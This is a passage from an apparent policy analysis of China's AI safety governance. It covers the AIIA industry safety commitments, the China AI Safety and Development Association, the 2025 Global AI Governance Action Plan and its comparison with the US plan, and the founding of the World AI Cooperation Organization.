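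AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) criticized DeepSeek's absence from this second round. That criticism is hard to assess because the revised text lists no companies. It describes the framework as launched by CnAISDA's members, and the founding members were universities, research labs and think tanks. DeepSeek remains on the original list.

CAICT announced in July 2025 that it would use disclosure and "test verification" (测试验证) to put the revised text into practice. In its report six months later, CAICT was still only suggesting that industry could use sandboxes and outside partners to check whether companies' disclosures were true, which implies that nobody was yet doing so systematically.

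One possible tool is the safety benchmark that CAICT and the AIIA already run with more than 30 other organizations. It has over a million test items, and its 2025 version covers frontier risks as well as content and data security. But Singer and colleagues caution that the quality and nature of tests by Chinese institutes, including CAICT, are sometimes unclear. A good benchmark score would also be weak evidence that a company had tested its model before release or given its safety team any authority.

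### How voluntary the pledge is

The AIIA presents the commitments as industry self-regulation, and no law required companies to sign. But CAICT, a state institute, says it drafted the text through the AIIA. Yu Xiaohui, who lectured the Politburo on future industries in January 2026, is both the head of CAICT and the AIIA's secretary-general. Two of the signatories belong to state-owned telecom groups, and the private ones need officials' cooperation to bring chatbots to market.

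The companies may still have had a choice. Moonshot was not among the first signatories and went on releasing models, so signing was evidently not a condition of doing business. A company that received a personal invitation from a ministry's institute may have found it harder to refuse, but there is no public record of how CAICT recruited the 17 companies.

The state ties could give the pledge more force than its wording suggests. In May 2019 the AIIA released a draft "joint pledge" on self-discipline, which New America's *Translation* (2019) introduced to English readers. Singer argues that recommendations from the AIIA's working groups became a foundation for China's later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The alliance was only one influence on those rules, but the case shows that its recommendations can contribute to binding law.

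CAICT could repeat this with the 2024 commitments. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes it as central to national AI standards, safety evaluations and company pledges. CAICT is already leading work on an industry standard for managing AI risks, whose requirements on organization, procedures and risk control overlap with the first commitment. Signatories could reasonably expect some of these duties to reappear in a standard that customers or regulators use.

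A company's signature is weak evidence of what its executives believe. They might have signed because they feared dangerous models, because their competitors were signing, or because they wanted good relations with MIIT.

### Whether the pledge answered Seoul

The timing suggests a connection to the Seoul commitments. The AIIA published the pledge seven months after the Seoul summit and seven weeks before the Paris summit, the deadline for the Seoul signatories to publish their safety frameworks. Chinese companies could therefore point to commitments of their own. The wording is stronger evidence. Singer found similar and sometimes identical language in the two texts and concluded that the Seoul commitments had directly inspired the Chinese pledge.

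In its 2026 report, CAICT describes its own pledge and then the Seoul commitments in the same paragraph. It summarizes the Seoul commitments as a promise to complete specified tests before release and leaves out the thresholds, which are the main thing missing from its own pledge.

CAICT also described the pledge's purpose differently in English and Chinese. In the English version of the 2025 revision, self-discipline is a foundation for gaining "the trust of the international community", while the same sentence in Chinese refers to 社会信任, the trust of society. The English wording fits the view that the pledge was partly a signal to foreigners, but the Chinese wording suggests that the drafters also wanted to reassure people at home.

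The 2019 draft shows that the AIIA was already using industry pledges four years before the White House obtained voluntary safety promises from 15 companies, and five years before the Seoul commitments. China also had domestic reasons to act in late 2024, after the Third Plenum had called for oversight of AI safety and TC260 had published its first Framework. Singer sees a familiar pattern in which Chinese institutions launch a domestic version of a foreign idea in the Party's vocabulary, because ideas with Chinese roots have more lasting legitimacy.

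The drafters very probably worked from the Seoul text, since domestic pressure alone would not produce identical phrases. But they left out the thresholds, the most demanding part of the original, which companies trying to look safer than their Western rivals would have had good reason to keep. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it was embracing AI, after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. If so, the thresholds were left out partly because of the desire for growth.

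### What outsiders can check

The commitments are easy to criticize for weak enforcement. The AIIA text provides no fine for a signatory that releases a model without red-teaming it, and no procedure for complaints or expulsion. A company could also claim to have complied after a very superficial test, because the commitments set no minimum number of testers, attacks or hours. Words such as "appropriate" and "realistic" leave further room for interpretation.

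Defenders can reply that before December 2024 there was no common list of duties to hold Chinese developers to. Journalists and researchers can now ask a signatory who is responsible for safety, check whether a new model's documentation describes its limits and risks, and ask for the results of the red-team tests. This reply is persuasive for the promises about teams and transparency, but much weaker for data encryption or internal risk baselines, which outsiders cannot see unless the company shows them.

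The Seoul commitments are easier to check than the AIIA pledge in at least one respect, because they require companies to publish a safety framework, while the pledge has no single document whose absence would be as obvious. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that compliance was patchy around the world and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. Outsiders could not confirm that written thresholds had made Zhipu, MiniMax or 01.AI more careful, but the publication requirement made their failure visible.

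CAICT has since moved somewhat closer to the Seoul approach. In its 2026 report, it advises developers to define criteria for frontier risks, which would determine how much danger they are willing to accept, and cites OpenAI as a company that does this. For ordinary red lines, it cites Alibaba, which has rules on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property.

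## The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025

In July 2025 CAICT reissued the company commitments under the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), founded that February. CnAISDA is a network of eight Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks. It presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Those institutes are state-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, whereas CnAISDA leaves testing to its members.

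### China's absence from the first network of institutes

Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. At the Seoul summit six months later, a group of governments agreed to link such institutes in a network. China sent representatives to Seoul but did not join the agreement. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco on November 21, 2024, with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Its *Mission statement* (2024) describes the members as safety institutes and "government mandated offices". China had no national body of either kind, though some Chinese experts attended parts of the meeting as individuals.

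DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) gives three possible reasons for China's absence. The bureaucracy may have moved slowly because it had no precedent for such a body. The organizers may have wanted only "like-minded" countries. Or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited.

There is good evidence of delay inside China. Singer and colleagues found that several groups seemed to be competing to become the national institute in 2024. In June, Chinese panelists at a Beijing conference welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute, and Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network". New safety institutions then opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. In September, Zeng showed a slide at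 the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which is almost exactly the Chinese name CnAISDA later took. The year ended without an official announcement.

The evidence for deliberate exclusion is weaker. According to Geopolitechs, whose author attended side events in Paris, the Chinese delegation thought Washington had built the network to standardize model testing within the West and leave China out. That belief explains why Beijing wanted to join, but it does not show what the organizers intended. Kenya and Singapore were members, and Britain had invited China to Bletchley despite strong criticism. The delay and the doubts about an invitation may also have reinforced each other. Other governments could easily leave out a country with no institute, and Chinese officials had less reason to settle the contest while membership was uncertain.

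### The launch in Paris

CnAISDA debuted on February 11, 2025, at an official side event of the Paris AI summit. *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), the organizers' own account from the Institute for AI International Governance, reports more than 150 registrations at the venue and 140,000 viewers online. Xue Lan, who heads that institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, chaired the meeting. He said CnAISDA would represent China in talks with AI safety institutes worldwide and help carry out Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative.

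China's absence from the San Francisco meeting influenced the place and form of the launch. In Paris, CnAISDA could introduce itself to governments that already had AI safety institutes, and it was listed among the summit's side events as the Chinese equivalent of one. Its website was only in English. By then Canada, France and India had each divided the role among existing organizations, so a coalition was no longer unusual. A coalition also meant that Beijing did not have to choose among the rival bidders.

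At its launch, CnAISDA presented six proposals for international cooperation. Under these proposals, the United Nations would have the central role in AI governance, which is China's usual position, but safety institutes would also have an active role. CnAISDA called for scientific agreement on red lines and for ways to stop dangerous models from spreading. The proposals mention AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", a subject largely missing from the summit's final statement. Singer and colleagues note that when France and India announced their institutes a month earlier, neither mentioned AI that people might be unable to control.

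The proposals are slightly more demanding in English than in Chinese. The English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, while the Chinese version calls only for early warning of such systems (进行预警). This may be only a translator's choice, but the Chinese company pledge had also left out thresholds.

### Members, backers and name

The eight founding members are:

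- universities: Tsinghua and Peking University
- research institutes and state-backed laboratories: the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- think tanks under the industry ministry, MIIT: CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)

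Tsinghua is the center of the network and provides its address and telephone number. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist there, leads the Qi Zhi Institute and is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in his field. Xue advises the State Council. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who is also at Tsinghua, has been CnAISDA's main public advocate, although its website did not list her. In February 2025, the site named ten experts but no director. The experts included Zeng and, according to AI Frontiers, Zhou Bowen, who heads the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

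CCID is the least expected member. It works mainly on industrial development, coordinates more than 20 organizations, including the semiconductor industry association, and does some work for the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it might provide administrative support or represent the "development" part of CnAISDA's name. The safety institutes set up in Beijing and Shanghai in 2024 are not members, though Zeng leads the one in Beijing.

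Fu wrote in February 2025 that CnAISDA's founders had "government support", but no serving official had yet confirmed it. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that the first public confirmation came in July from Huo Fupeng, who heads a research center on innovation at the economic planning ministry, the NDRC. Singer and colleagues had guessed a month earlier that the NDRC might be the sponsor. Huo's remark is consistent with that guess but doesn't prove it, because he referred only to "the government". MIIT is also connected to CnAISDA through CAICT and CCID.

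CnAISDA's full Chinese name is 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, or "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The last word, *wangluo* (网络), means "network", which is accurate because the organization joins existing institutions that keep their own staff and leaders. "Association" may have been chosen for the English name to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The English name also puts safety before development, reversing the Chinese order. Singer and colleagues think this may reflect a wish to emphasize safety to foreigners while keeping development as the priority at home. The English name was not settled at first. Fu used "Network", and the organizers' report on the Paris event has "safety" first in some places and "development" first in others.

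### Functions and powers

CnAISDA's most important function is to represent China abroad. Foreign institutes that want to discuss the risks of advanced models now have an obvious organization to contact, whereas before they had to choose among a dozen Chinese ones. CnAISDA's second function is to give its experts a shared platform, which may help them when they advise the government. Third, it brings its members together on joint projects, such as the revised company commitments and work on safety standards. Research under its own name is its least important function.

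| | CnAISDA | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Coalition of existing institutions | New government body | New government body |
| Staff and budget | None of its own in 2025 | More than 100 full-time staff; £50 million a year (about $68 million) | Government staff within the Commerce Department |
| Testing | Left to members | Tests companies' models for dangerous abilities | Tests companies' models for dangerous abilities |
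| Legal power to demand a test | None known | None in early 2025; companies gave access voluntarily | None in early 2025; companies gave access voluntarily |
| Name after 2025 | Unchanged in Chinese | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |

CnAISDA differs most from the British and American institutes in money, staff and access to models. Those institutes also began without the power to force companies to submit models, but they had employees who could test a model when a company agreed. CnAISDA has no such team, though several of its members do. Singer and colleagues list CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory among them.

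The CAC has the power that all three bodies lack, but its safety assessments mostly concern content. CnAISDA's members employ experts on catastrophic risk but have no known right to examine another developer's unreleased model. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, an American research and cultural organization, finds little public evidence that even the Shanghai AI Laboratory has such a right. He calls the laboratory perhaps the most technically capable institution in China for this work. It also builds its own models, so rival companies might hesitate to hand theirs over.

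Soon after CnAISDA's launch, both of its main counterparts dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute three days after the Paris event. The government wanted it to focus on crime and national security threats, including weapons and cyberattacks, rather than on bias and free speech. The change is hard to express in Chinese because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

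The American change was more awkward for China, which had created a partner for the American AI safety institute just as that institute was becoming more openly competitive. Its founding director resigned shortly after Donald Trump became president in January 2025, and in June the Commerce Department turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center kept many of its earlier functions, but the department also asked it to assess the AI systems of America's adversaries and to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In February 2026, NIST, the standards agency that houses the center, promised that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the international network (NIST 2026).

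The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced in December 2025 that the network would become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. When the network met in Seoul in 2026, UK AISI (2026) listed the same ten members as in 2024, so China had still not joined more than a year after CnAISDA was founded. India, which had also announced an institute in early 2025, was not on the list either, so the members may simply not have expanded the group.

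### Activities since the launch

CnAISDA's most visible success was a three-hour plenary on development and safety that it organized at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2025. It was the first main session in the conference's history to focus explicitly on safety. The speakers included Huo, a vice mayor of Shanghai, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known Western scientists who warn about advanced AI. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Concordia AI considered his warning significant because CAICT influences testing and standards.

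The plenary's most specific product was the revised set of company commitments. According to Concordia, a website that CAICT and the industry alliance launched for the commitments listed five new signatories: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecom equipment maker ZTE, and the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. The additions broadened the pledge but did not include any of China's leading developers of frontier models, such as Moonshot.

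CnAISDA also hosted panels that year on subjects such as technical verification, meaning ways to check whether others are keeping to an agreement on AI. According to AI Frontiers, many in the audience were probably hearing about these ideas for the first time. In late 2025, it concluded that overall CnAISDA had taken little substantive action against risks on a global scale.

The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) describes a smaller event that CnAISDA organized at the 2026 conference. More than 70 people met on July 18 to discuss how to test frontier models and whether countries could recognize one another's safety standards. Yao named three main categories of risk: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". Xu Wei of Tsinghua spoke about safety benchmarks, and a researcher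 from the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a model for grading how mature an organization's safety work is.

The guests included members of delegations from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. Their attendance at a closed-door meeting is better evidence of foreign interest than a large public session would be, since people are more likely to discuss technical problems frankly in private. But the organizers named no foreign safety institute among the participants and announced no joint test. They also listed the role of safety research institutions as a discussion topic, 17 months after CnAISDA's launch.

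Its other foreign contacts have mostly gone through its members. Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has used Inspect, the British institute's testing software. Cooperation with Americans became harder in March 2025, when the US government put BAAI on the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed organizations. The listing does not forbid conversation, but a technical discussion about testing a model can easily include information that could help improve it, so American researchers have reason to be careful.

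CnAISDA does not appear to have published a model evaluation or a major research report under its own name, though its members have. Triolo argues that foreigners were wrong to keep looking for a single Chinese safety institute, because China has deliberately divided the work among laboratories, universities and standards bodies, as it has done in semiconductors and biotechnology. Under this arrangement CnAISDA does not need its own laboratory, but somebody still has to combine the members' findings and decide what happens when a model fails a test, which Triolo describes as the remaining challenge.

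### A seat at the table and standing at home

The case that Beijing mainly wanted to take part in global discussions rests on how little it gave CnAISDA, which had official support but no known budget, staff or authority over Chinese developers. It launched in a foreign capital with a website that Chinese readers could not easily use, three months after other countries had formed a network without China. A government worried chiefly about dangerous models at home would probably have begun by hiring people to test them. Singer and colleagues conclude that officials backed CnAISDA mostly to join global discussions, and DigiChina read the launch in much the same way.

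CnAISDA's founders had addressed AI safety years before they formed the association. Fu led work on a set of AI principles in 2019 that included keeping the technology safe and controllable. Xue chaired the expert committee behind the science ministry's 2021 ethical norms, which called for AI to remain under human control. The network of institutes did not yet exist, so neither could have been trying to join it. These early texts covered many subjects and are only modest evidence of concern about catastrophe. Later statements were much blunter. In 2023 Zeng signed a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

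Yao has been the most outspoken of them. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), he helped start the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023, with Bengio and others. The group has since met five times, most recently in London in 2026. He has given similar warnings inside China, telling the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

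The founders' concern and the government's diplomatic aims can both be real, because the two groups could support CnAISDA for different reasons. The government's aims best explain why CnAISDA is a light, outward-facing organization that places no burden on Chinese companies. The founders' views better explain why the launch document discussed existential risk. Diplomacy could also explain that language if CnAISDA needed it to join the institutes that Western governments had created to study this risk, but the need had weakened by February 2025. In Paris, the American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. CnAISDA could have left catastrophe out, as France and India had done, without looking irresponsible.

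The founders were concerned about risk but still cared about China's interests. In her article announcing CnAISDA, Fu disputed Bengio's warnings about open-source models. She conceded that they are easier to misuse but argued that their openness helps others find faults. Her position, like TC260's later comparison of open and closed models, also suits Chinese developers.

It is harder to judge whether CnAISDA has raised its founders' standing at home. An NDRC official praised the Shanghai AI Laboratory's approach to safety at the 2025 plenary, and a state conference gave these experts one of its main stages. Pekingnology, a newsletter on China, reports that *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, interviewed Xue in July 2026 about the dangers of AI. But the newspaper had other reasons to interview him, since he had advised the government long before CnAISDA existed and the interview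 appeared shortly after Xi spoke in Shanghai about AI safety.

Despite its standing, the association does not yet have authority over developers. After visiting Shanghai in July 2026, Alvin Wang Graylin, also of the Asia Society, wrote that people close to China's regulators still understood "safety" mainly as security and control of information. He found that loss of control over AI was gaining attention in some safety institutions but remained largely absent from the priorities of the companies that build the models.

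## The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 and the organization that followed

On July 26, 2025, at WAIC in Shanghai, where CnAISDA also held its plenary, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a new international organization for AI. Three days earlier, the White House had released a plan for winning the AI race, and some American commentators described the two plans as a duel. A year later, 29 states signed an agreement to found Li's proposed organization, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The action plan and WAICO both have a safety component, but they are mainly about spreading AI.

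### The 13 points

The official English version of the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025) is about 1,400 words long, excluding the introduction. The table sorts its 13 points by subject and gives the approximate length of each.

| Subject | Point | What the drafters call for | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 1. Opportunities | Everyone helps build infrastructure and spread AI | 78 |
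| Development | 2. Innovation | Joint research platforms, fewer "technology barriers" | 91 |
| Development | 3. Industry | AI in factories, health care, farming and self-driving cars | 85 |
| Development | 5. Open source | Cross-border developer communities, shared documentation, safety guidelines | 146 |
| Development | 6. Data | Freer lawful flow of data, shared datasets, privacy | 91 |
| Development | 7. Energy | Efficiency standards, low-power chips | 94 |
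| Development | 9. Public services | Governments adopt reliable AI first and assess its safety regularly | 109 |
| Access | 4. Infrastructure | Power, networks and computing, with help for poorer countries | 86 |
| Access | 11. UN digital compact | The UN as main channel, support for its two new AI bodies | 134 |
| Access | 12. Capacity building | Joint laboratories, training, datasets | 129 |
| Standards | 8. Standards and norms | More dialogue among national and international standards bodies | 108 |
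| Standards | 13. Forums | Exchanges among companies, researchers and regulators | 102 |
| Safety | 10. AI safety | Risk assessment, testing, information sharing, emergency response | 163 |

By this sorting, development takes up about half of the plan, access for poorer countries a quarter, standards 15 percent and safety 12 percent. Some points could be sorted differently. Infrastructure, for instance, is also a development aim, and the points on open source, public services, capacity building and forums include phrases about safety. Even with those phrases, safety would take up less than a sixth of the text. But point 10, on safety, is the longest of the 13, so the drafters did not treat it as a formality.

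In point 10, the Action Plan calls for "a widely recognized safety governance framework". Countries would grade AI systems by risk, test them, and share information about threats. They would also prepare for emergencies, make AI services traceable to prevent misuse, and spend more on research into how models work. Most of this was already in the first edition of TC260's Framework, published ten months earlier.

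Every sentence of point 10, on safety, begins with "We need to", and none names a government, agency or developer. If a British laboratory discovered that a Chinese open-weight model was unusually good at writing malicious software, it should share the information under point 10, but the plan does not specify who should receive the warning or what the recipient should then do. Point 12 is a little more specific. It encourages "leading countries in AI" to help others, including by building platforms on which countries recognize one another's safety assessments.

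The plan is also milder than earlier Chinese texts. Xi's 2023 initiative asked developers to keep AI under human control at all times, while the 2025 plan only lists "controllability" among its principles. It doesn't mention weapons or AI systems that escape control, although TC260 had warned about both. The drafters may have thought that governments still trying to get reliable electricity and computing power would care more about access. The plan also omits the 2023 initiative's complaints about American policy, apart from a much softer call to remove technology barriers.

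### America's AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has the words "Winning the Race" above its title. Its introduction, signed by two of President Trump's technology advisers and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, compares the contest over AI to the space race. The plan has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure and international affairs. AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan* counts 90 policy actions in it.

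| Question | United States, July 23, 2025 | China, July 26, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Global dominance" in AI | Worldwide development and governance of AI |
| Audience | Federal agencies, many of them named for each task | "All parties", mostly without assigned tasks |
| Regulation | Repeal or revise rules that hinder AI | Coordinate rules and develop common standards |
| Open models | Encourage American ones, partly for their "geostrategic value" | Build international open-source communities, with safety guidelines |
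| The other country | Counter Chinese influence; test Chinese models for censorship | Not mentioned |
| Risks of advanced models | Sections on control of AI, national security tests and biosecurity | General risk tests |

The two governments differ most on regulation. The White House wants agencies to find and remove rules that slow AI down, and to consider limiting AI funding for states whose laws might make the money less effective. In its plan, China asks for "innovation-friendly" policy but also for common safety rules. Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership* describes the Chinese plan's overall tone as unfavorable to deregulation.

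The two governments are much closer on open models. The White House argues that such models could become global standards in parts of business and research, and wants the leading ones to rest on "American values". Chinese officials present open-source AI as something for all countries to share. Either way, a country gains customers and influence when others build on its models.

The American plan treats China as a competitor to beat and a source of unwelcome rules. The White House wants CAISI, the former American safety institute, to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. It also complains of Chinese influence in international bodies. Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* suggests that "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct annoyed the drafters more than Chinese influence did. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* supports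 the aim of countering China in these bodies but describes the tone toward partners as somewhat antagonistic, since the plan presents them mostly as potential customers or obstacles.

Both the Chinese and American plans address AI safety. The headings on the White House's web page for the American plan include research on interpretability and control, an "evaluations ecosystem", biosecurity, and tests of frontier models for national security risks. The American plan is therefore more specific than the Chinese one about the most extreme dangers. China covers those dangers in TC260's Framework, which it wrote mainly for domestic readers.

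The comparison is also uneven because the White House was instructing its own government, while Chinese diplomats were making proposals to other governments. China's domestic AI+ initiative of August 2025 would be a better match for the American plan. Comparing only the July texts makes China look more cooperative than its domestic policy suggests.

### Was China answering Washington?

Both dates had been set well in advance, although the three-day gap makes the Chinese plan look like a reply to the American one. A press invitation from the WAIC Organizing Committee (2025), dated June 25, already gives July 26 to 28 for the conference forums. The Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government* (2025) shows that by July 10 the program included a high-level meeting on global AI governance. The foreign ministry's coordinator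 for AI attended that briefing. Trump's order of January 23, 2025 had called for an action plan within 180 days, or by July 22, and the White House released its plan a day late.

The plan builds on Xi's 2023 initiative, according to *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) from ANSI, the body that coordinates American standards. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), issued at the previous year's conference, already combined AI development with "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness". The introduction to the 2025 plan uses the same four nouns in the same order.

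Ten bodies hosted the 2025 conference, including the foreign ministry, the NDRC, MIIT and the CAC, so it is very unlikely that officials read the American plan on July 23 and agreed on 13 points of their own by July 26. They could have changed a few phrases, sharpened Li's speech or given the Chinese plan more publicity. They could conceivably have added the proposal for a new organization, which had few details at first. But Chinese diplomatic announcements are often vague, so the lack of detail is only weak evidence of haste.

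Chinese officials could roughly predict the American plan before seeing it. Trump had revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety in January, and Vice President Vance had told the Paris summit in February that the United States meant to win. Beijing had half a year to prepare a contrasting message. The Chinese drafters were most likely responding to the direction of American policy with proposals they had been developing since 2023, and the White House's timing probably made the contrast more visible than they could have arranged themselves.

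### From proposal to signing

Xi raised the proposed organization at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea on November 1, 2025. By June 2026 the government was preparing to establish it, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement for China in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, the day before that year's WAIC opened. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization headquartered in Shanghai. Xi announced its creation in his speech to the conference on July 17.

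Eight more states signed on July 30 and 31, as Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports. That made 37. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists them by region, counting Russia as Asian:

- Asia (16): China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Laos, Cambodia, Myanmar, Indonesia, Malaysia, Brunei, Vietnam, Pakistan, Oman and Iran
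- Africa (13): Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Zambia
- Latin America and the Caribbean (5): Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua and Venezuela
- Europe (3): Belarus, Georgia and Serbia

The United States, the large western European countries, Japan and South Korea are not among the founders. Developing Telecoms' *China calls for cooperation on AI with foundation of WAICO* warns that the lack of any major US-aligned founder could split AI governance into rival sets of standards and laws. India, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and Thailand are also absent, and they matter more for judging China's appeal because they do business with both powers. Any state can still apply, so their absence does not amount to a refusal. Thailand's prime minister spoke at the opening of the 2026 conference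 and, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026), was among the guests who expressed confidence in WAICO.

Kenya is the only signatory that also belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes.

### WAICO's powers

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, examines WAICO's founding agreement article by article. The organization has four purposes: making AI available to all, creating an open and fair environment for its development, narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries, and dealing jointly with AI's risks. It may work only on civilian AI, so it cannot address autonomous weapons or military command systems.

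The agreement gives WAICO a Council, where member states make decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The organization is meant to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, help members build skills, and coordinate their strategies, rules and technical standards. It is also meant to encourage joint research and open-source development, promote global governance of AI, and work with other international organizations.

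Suppose Zambia's health ministry wants software that reads chest X-rays. WAICO could help the ministry find a supplier, train staff to use the software and recommend a technical standard. None of the functions Magliveras lists would entitle WAICO to demand the software for testing, inspect the supplier or order a hospital to stop using it. Safety is one of WAICO's purposes, but the organization has no specific powers to pursue it. The Council may set up subsidiary bodies, so members could create a testing group later, but they would have to agree to give it money, experts and access to models.

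The Council tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can pass a decision, provided that two-thirds of all members attend. If all 37 signatories joined, 25 would have to attend, and 17 of those 25 could carry a vote. The agreement enters into force after only three states ratify it, and with three members, two could meet and make decisions in WAICO's name. Magliveras thinks the low ratification threshold guarantees an early start but would leave the organization's future in doubt if few other states joined.

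WAICO can take money from members, other governments, international organizations, companies and individuals, and can earn revenue from its projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, which must not distort the organization's aims. Members' dues will follow the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, with possible adjustments for ability to pay. A member can leave with at least a year's notice. In early August 2026, SESEC reported that WAICO was still settling its leadership.

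Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa can outvote China in the Council, so WAICO is not simply a Chinese agency. But China provides the headquarters and is the only member whose companies build models near the frontier. At the conference, Xi also offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses over five years, cooperation centers with six regional groups, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. The course places amount to only 1,000 a year for the whole developing world, but even a handful would make a noticeable difference to a small country with few AI specialists.

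### WAICO and the United Nations

China had already pursued similar aims at the UN. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI capacity building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions to use AI. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu 2026, Carnegie Endowment) notes that the resolution linked AI to sustainable development and national sovereignty. China and Zambia also lead a "Group of Friends" on the subject, with 80 countries and UN bodies, which runs seminars and other events. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind governments, so they gave up little by agreeing. Still, China gained a text that the whole membership had accepted, and much of WAICO's program is close to it.

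China's 2025 plan supported the UN's two AI bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly set the terms for both in August 2025, and neither can make binding rules. When the Dialogue first met in July 2026, the United States warned that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its low-cost open models as a public good, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which draws on Reuters.

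How WAICO fits with these bodies is disputed. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), summarizing the Chinese business magazine Caixin, describes it as an effort to shape governance outside the UN system. That is legally accurate, since WAICO is not a UN agency, but the political separation is less clear. Under its founding agreement, WAICO is supposed to support convergence with the UN's work, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative.

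Basu expects China to use WAICO to settle common positions among friendly governments and then bring them to the UN. The 37 signatories are fewer than a fifth of the UN's 193 members, so they could not win a General Assembly vote alone, but they could arrive with an agreed draft before other countries had decided what they wanted. Magliveras asks how the UN could leave WAICO out of its discussions if WAICO ever produced binding rules. Its members have announced no plan to write such rules.

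### Two other documents from the 2026 conference

On July 17, 2026, the NDRC, China's economic planning agency, and other departments issued a plan for international cooperation on AI. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that the plan covers eight areas, including data, computing power, open-source development, applications and training. The NDRC wants countries to jointly build international open-source communities and keep them "secure, and well-governed". It also published ten case studies of Chinese AI projects abroad. Economic planners are therefore running part of China's AI diplomacy, and they treat it largely as a way to spread the technology.

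The CAC issued an initiative on AI agents at the same conference, two months after its guidelines on agents for Chinese companies. The initiative invites others to take part and creates no legal duties. Still, a Chinese regulator brought a safety subject to a conference dominated by trade and development. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) reports that visitors signaled plans to buy a record 20.36 billion yuan (about $3 billion) of goods and services, 25 percent more than the year before.

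### A bid for influence, or a gap that Washington left

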